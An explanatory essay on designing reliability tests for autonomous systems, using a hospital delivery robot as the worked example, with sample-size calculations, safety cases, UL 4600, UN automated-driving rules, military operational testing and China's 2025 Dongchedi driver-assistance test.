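Next, the hospital defines the operational design domain. It might include six storeys of one building, day and night, with wet or dry floors and working lifts, but exclude operating theatres and fire alarms. The evaluator should report how many delivery requests fall outside the domain. A robot that completes 99% of its trips but has to refuse a third of requests would be much less useful than one that completes 99% of all requests.

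The evaluator then draws trips at random, along with their times of day, from the hospital's delivery records for the past year and doesn't show them to the maker in advance. Spreading the trips over several weeks reduces the chance that one lucky circumstance, such as a quiet ward, affects them all. The evaluator should also report results for night trips separately. If a tenth of trips take place at night, a robot that fails on one in ten of those but never during the day still succeeds on 99% of trips overall.

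A random sample of trips will contain few rare hazards, so the evaluator should also stage some, such as a bed blocking the corridor or a visitor stepping out of a lift while looking at a phone. DGITM's *Use of scenarios for safety demonstration* (2023), a French transport ministry document on automated vehicles, recommends including other people's unsafe behaviour if it is reasonably foreseeable. The evaluator should report the staged trips in a separate table, because mixing them with the random trips would make the robot look less reliable than it is in ordinary use.

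The success criterion has to require that the robot bring the right box undamaged to the right ward, on time, without touching anyone or leaving the box unlocked. Before the test, two nurses could use the criterion to score the same ten recorded trips separately. If they disagree about a trip, the criterion needs clearer wording.

People will sometimes help the robot, so the evaluator has to decide beforehand what counts as help. Stepping aside in a corridor is ordinary behaviour, but moving a chair out of the robot's way or pressing the lift button for it counts as help. Remote help is harder to classify. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a website that tracks vehicle rules, summarises a British paper that distinguishes between watching a vehicle, giving its software information, driving it remotely and disabling its automation. In the hospital test, all of these except watching would count as help.

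If the robot delivers all 299 boxes but needs help with 12, the evaluator should publish both the 100% delivery rate and the 96% of trips that the robot completed by itself. An attendant who stops the robot because a collision seems likely should record a failure, even though nobody can know whether the robot would have stopped in time.

### Why the hospital needs 299 trips, or 473

To support a 99% success rate at 95% confidence, the robot needs 299 trips without a failure, because a robot with a true rate of exactly 99% would manage that just under 5% of the time (0.99^299 ≈ 0.0495). If the hospital permits one failure, it has to add the probability of exactly one failure:

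0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. The same method gives 628 trips if the hospital permits two failures. The longer tests give a robot that is more than 99% reliable a better chance of passing, without making it easier for a 99% robot to pass.

| Trips | Most failures permitted | Chance that a 99.5% robot passes | Chance that a 99.9% robot passes |
|---|---|---|---|
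| 299 | 0 | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 39% | 97% |

A robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time meets the 99% claim but will fail even the longest of these tests more often than not, so a maker that expects to pass needs a robot with a success rate considerably higher than 99%.

The hospital must choose a row before the first trip. Suppose it plans 299 trips but extends the test to 473 if it sees one failure. A robot with a true success rate of 99% would then pass about 7.6% of the time, above the 5% limit. A hospital that wants to check results along the way should use a sequential test.

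### Who runs the test and what they publish

The evaluator should not work for the maker or earn more if the robot passes. Porters who have had the normal training should operate the robot, since the engineers who built it will know how to avoid its weaknesses. The maker can check the equipment before the test begins but should not adjust anything between trips.

The hospital should publish the plan before the test and every result afterwards, including trips that the evaluator abandoned. Robotaxi data show why the total number of trips matters as much as the list of failures. Teoh and colleagues found that 1,692 federal crash records described only 977 separate incidents. Even after removing the duplicates, they could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because American companies don't have to report their mileage nationally and the others published little or none.

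A useful result would fit in a few lines: "Software version 4.2 completed 472 of 473 randomly chosen deliveries without help, on six floors, over 24 days. On the remaining trip, the robot went to the wrong ward. The lower bound on its success rate is 99%." The software version is included because the maker has to repeat the test after an update or justify relying on the old result.

### Safety cases and UL 4600

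A hospital can insist on a test because it is the customer. Pedestrians have no contract with robotaxi companies, so they depend on standards and regulators.

UL, an American standards organisation, first published UL 4600, its standard for autonomous vehicles and similar products, in 2020. Koopman, the automated-vehicle specialist who analysed the Cruise crash, led the drafting. The standard requires the developer to write a safety case and someone independent to assess it. It does not set a maximum crash rate or prescribe a particular road test.

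One claim in the hospital robot's safety case might be that the robot will not injure a patient by pinning them against a wall. The argument could be that its sensors detect people, it moves slowly near them, and its bumper stops the motors on contact. The evidence would include detection tests with people in wheelchairs and measurements of the bumper's force. An assessor could ask what happens if a blanket covers the bumper.

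UL 4600 also contains long lists of hazards and common mistakes. Developers have to address each item or explain why it doesn't apply. A list like this could have made Uber's engineers write down how their software would handle a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk. Developers also have to monitor whether their assumptions hold in service. If the hospital robot's safety case assumes that people rarely leave beds in the corridor, the maker has to count how often they do.

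The main weakness of a safety case is that the developer writes it and wants it to succeed. In 2006, fourteen people died when a Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan. A British inquiry found in 2009 that the Nimrod's safety case had missed serious dangers, partly because the people preparing it assumed that the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case therefore needs an assessor who is willing to reject it and test results that the developer could not select.

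### The United Nations rules

The United Nations has written rules for fully automated vehicles that also rely on a safety case. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a vehicle must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. To show this, the manufacturer has to combine several kinds of evidence:

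- Auditors examine how the manufacturer manages safety, from development to the vehicle's time on the road.
- Simulations can cover thousands of variations of a hazard, but the manufacturer has to show that the simulator is credible.
- Track tests can check the real sensors and brakes against staged hazards.
- Road tests expose the vehicle to traffic that nobody has arranged.
- After launch, the manufacturer has to monitor the vehicles and report safety problems to the authorities.

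Combining the methods makes sense because each has different gaps. For instance, a simulator might not reproduce glare on a wet road, and a track test can include only hazards that someone thought of.

The rules do not specify how many trials are enough. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft, notes that the rules set no quantitative performance requirements. Japan's representative told the UN forum that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). This flexibility lets an authority require different evidence for a slow shuttle than for a motorway lorry. But two authorities could also reach different conclusions about the same vehicle, and the public would have no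 common figure for comparing them.

CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self driving cars* reported that the forum adopted the rules in two votes on 24 June 2026. One vote was under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada, and that text is now Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The other was under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise each other's vehicle approvals. That version will become UN Regulation No. 185.

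Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in mid-November. UN News had predicted in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the rules would take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives governments six months from 30 July to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the 62 members, meaning at least 13, object. That seems unlikely because the June vote was unanimous.

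Officials are still working out how to apply the rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists a first implementation workshop in October and a guidance document, dated 13 November, on matters such as what evidence manufacturers should provide.

The rules do not automatically bind American companies. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement uses its own process to adopt all or part of a regulation, and gives written notice if it can't. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy this regulation into its law. NHTSA is instead collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include a chapter on safety cases. China's representative described a national regulation that is based on the UN draft but more detailed, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026).

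European rules for cars that park themselves are more specific. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can order extra scenarios. Testers must place an obstacle in several locations, such as behind a curve and at the bottom of a ramp. However, the manufacturer specifies the "smallest relevant object" that the car must detect. If the authority accepted an adult-sized dummy as that object, it would learn little about whether the car would stop for a toddler.

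None of this yet helps much with delivery robots. UN expert groups have said only that these robots may need a vehicle category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

### Operational testing in the American military

American defence procurement separates sellers from testers more strictly. By law, a major weapons programme can't move beyond low-rate production until it has completed operational testing. In these tests, ordinary troops use the equipment under realistic combat conditions, and the contractor's staff can't take part unless they would do the same job in combat. The hospital follows the same principle by using its own porters.

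In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to oversee these tests. The director approves the test plans for major programmes and reports to Congress on whether the testing was adequate and whether the equipment is effective and suitable for combat. A contractor therefore can't use a successful demonstration in place of a poor test.

The director can't force the military to cancel a weapon that does badly. The office also needs enough people to examine the tests, and in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut that left it with about half its staff. Hospitals and city governments that hire outside evaluators face a similar problem on a smaller scale, since an evaluator with too little money or time has to rely on the maker's data.

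### What a staged failure can prove

In July 2025 the Chinese car outlet Dongchedi tested 36 car models with driver-assistance systems in staged dangerous situations. The systems all require an attentive driver. *Chinese Car Media Organizes ADAS Test, Triggering Safety Debate and Industry Response* (Luo, 2025) reports that each model had one attempt at each of 15 scenarios. No model passed them all, and the average pass rate was 35.74%. In the scenario where a child ran into the road, 58% of the cars stopped safely.

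A single failure can be strong evidence against an ambitious claim. Suppose a maker says its car stops for a child 99% of the time, and the car fails its only attempt. If the claim were true, this would happen only 1% of the time. But the failure doesn't show how often the car would stop, since a car with a 95% success rate also fails one attempt in 20. A pass would have been even less informative, because a car that stops only half the time has a 50% chance of passing a single attempt.

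This reasoning works only if the evaluator chose the attempt beforehand. If all 36 models faced all 15 scenarios, there were 540 attempts. Even if every car succeeded 99% of the time, about five attempts would fail, and a critic could publish only those clips. Such selection can't explain Dongchedi's results, because at the average pass rate about 350 of the attempts failed.

The staging also has to be fair. Critics alleged that people had interfered with some runs and that some cars had blocked sensors. Dongchedi replied that it had tested every car under standardised conditions and that the results applied only to those scenarios. Complete recordings from inside each car would have been a better answer. The state broadcaster CCTV had presented the test as a joint project, then removed its name from its post, so viewers couldn't be sure who was responsible for the method.

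Some hazards may also be unavoidable. An evaluator can check this by having several attentive people drive through the same scenario without knowing what will happen. If most of them also hit the obstacle, a car's failure is weak evidence of a software fault.

Dongchedi said that it wanted to teach the public about the limits of driver assistance. Dozens of current models failed its test in situations that a driver could plausibly meet, which shows that drivers can't leave the driving to these systems. But many people treated the results as a ranking. TechNode's *Tesla tops China state broadcaster driver assistance test* (2025) called Tesla's system the top-rated one, and Elon Musk promoted a post about its "top results". The headline of Electrek's *Chinese real-world self-driving test* (2025) reported 216 crashes, but 216 was the total number of highway attempts (36 cars in six scenarios),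 and not all of them failed, since Tesla's cars passed five of the six scenarios.

The cars probably did differ in ability, since chance alone is a poor explanation for the spread in results. Fifteen of the 36 models failed every highway scenario. If all 36 were equally good, a pass rate of about 14% would best explain that many complete failures, but at that rate there would be only about a 1% chance of any model passing five scenarios.

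The exact order is much less certain. In the city scenarios, Tesla's Model X passed eight out of nine and its Model 3 passed five. If both cars had a true pass rate of 72%, their combined average, and the scenarios were equally hard, their scores would still differ by three or more about 18% of the time. A buyer who chose the Model X over the Model 3 because of these results might be relying on a chance difference.

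Dongchedi could have reduced this uncertainty without repeating every test. It could have picked 20 combinations of car and scenario at random and run each five more times, adding 100 runs to the existing 540. If the cars nearly always repeated their first result, the original passes and failures would deserve more trust.

A ranking also depends on what the testers measure. In the same year Euro NCAP, the European car-safety organisation, rated assisted-driving systems in nine cars and judged that Tesla could do better. It criticised Tesla for misleading customers through Autopilot's name and marketing (*Kia, Porsche, Renault, and Toyota raise the standard for Assisted Driving systems*, 2025). Euro NCAP considers how well a system informs drivers and keeps them involved, as well as whether it helps to avoid a crash. Both organisations could be right, since a system can avoid obstacles well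 while encouraging its driver to stop watching the road.

### Cost

The hospital test is affordable, though makers may object that this much testing is too expensive. If an attendant spends 15 minutes on each of 473 trips, the test takes about 118 hours of the attendant's time, spread over just over three weeks at 20 trips a day. A bad robot takes much less time to test, because the evaluator can stop as soon as the robot exceeds the permitted number of failures. A robot that fails a tenth of its trips would reach its second failure after 20 trips on average.

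The objection is much stronger for rare harms. Showing 99.9% reliability takes 2,995 trips without a failure, and serious injuries should be far rarer than one trip in 1,000. No hospital can measure a rate that low directly before it starts using the robot. A hospital can begin with attendants and a few robots, and count near misses as well as collisions.

Near misses are useful only if they are related to real accidents. GlobalAutoRegs summarises a European Commission analysis of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes in a large driving dataset. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, each picked at random, a researcher could use the distance to the vehicle ahead to identify the crash about 88% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. The hospital would need to find out whether a similar measure, such as the robot's distance from people when it brakes, predicts collisions in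 its corridors.

### Gaming the test

A maker can also tune its robot to a known test. Random trips make this difficult, because the easiest way to prepare for them is to build a robot that works throughout the hospital. The evaluator should keep the staged hazards secret and replace them after each test.

A less obvious way to cheat is to repeat the test and report only the passes. A robot with a true success rate of 99% has nearly a 5% chance of passing the test once. If its maker runs the test at ten hospitals, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%. Hospitals can prevent this by registering every test publicly before it starts and treating an unpublished result as a failure.

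### Software that changes every few weeks

A test that takes three weeks can't keep up with weekly updates. A hospital can ask the maker to release fewer updates, and it can run a shorter test on each one before installing it on every robot. Fifty random trips would almost certainly reveal a serious problem, since a robot whose success rate had fallen to 90% would have a 99.5% chance of failing at least once. A decline to 98% is harder to notice, because the robot would have only a 64% chance of failing at all during the test. The hospital should therefore install the update on one or two robots first and keep counting failures.

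If the maker says an update changed only one part of the software, such as the part that calls the lift, that can be a good reason to repeat only the trips that use the lift. This reason is much weaker when one AI model controls everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing the robot's movements, because retraining the model to use lifts better could also change how it behaves around wheelchairs. Japan has asked the UN's experts to consider whether automated cars built this way need additional rules, because it is hard to tell how such a model reaches its decisions or what caused an accident. Until makers can show which behaviour an update leaves unchanged, a hospital should repeat the full test after a major retraining.
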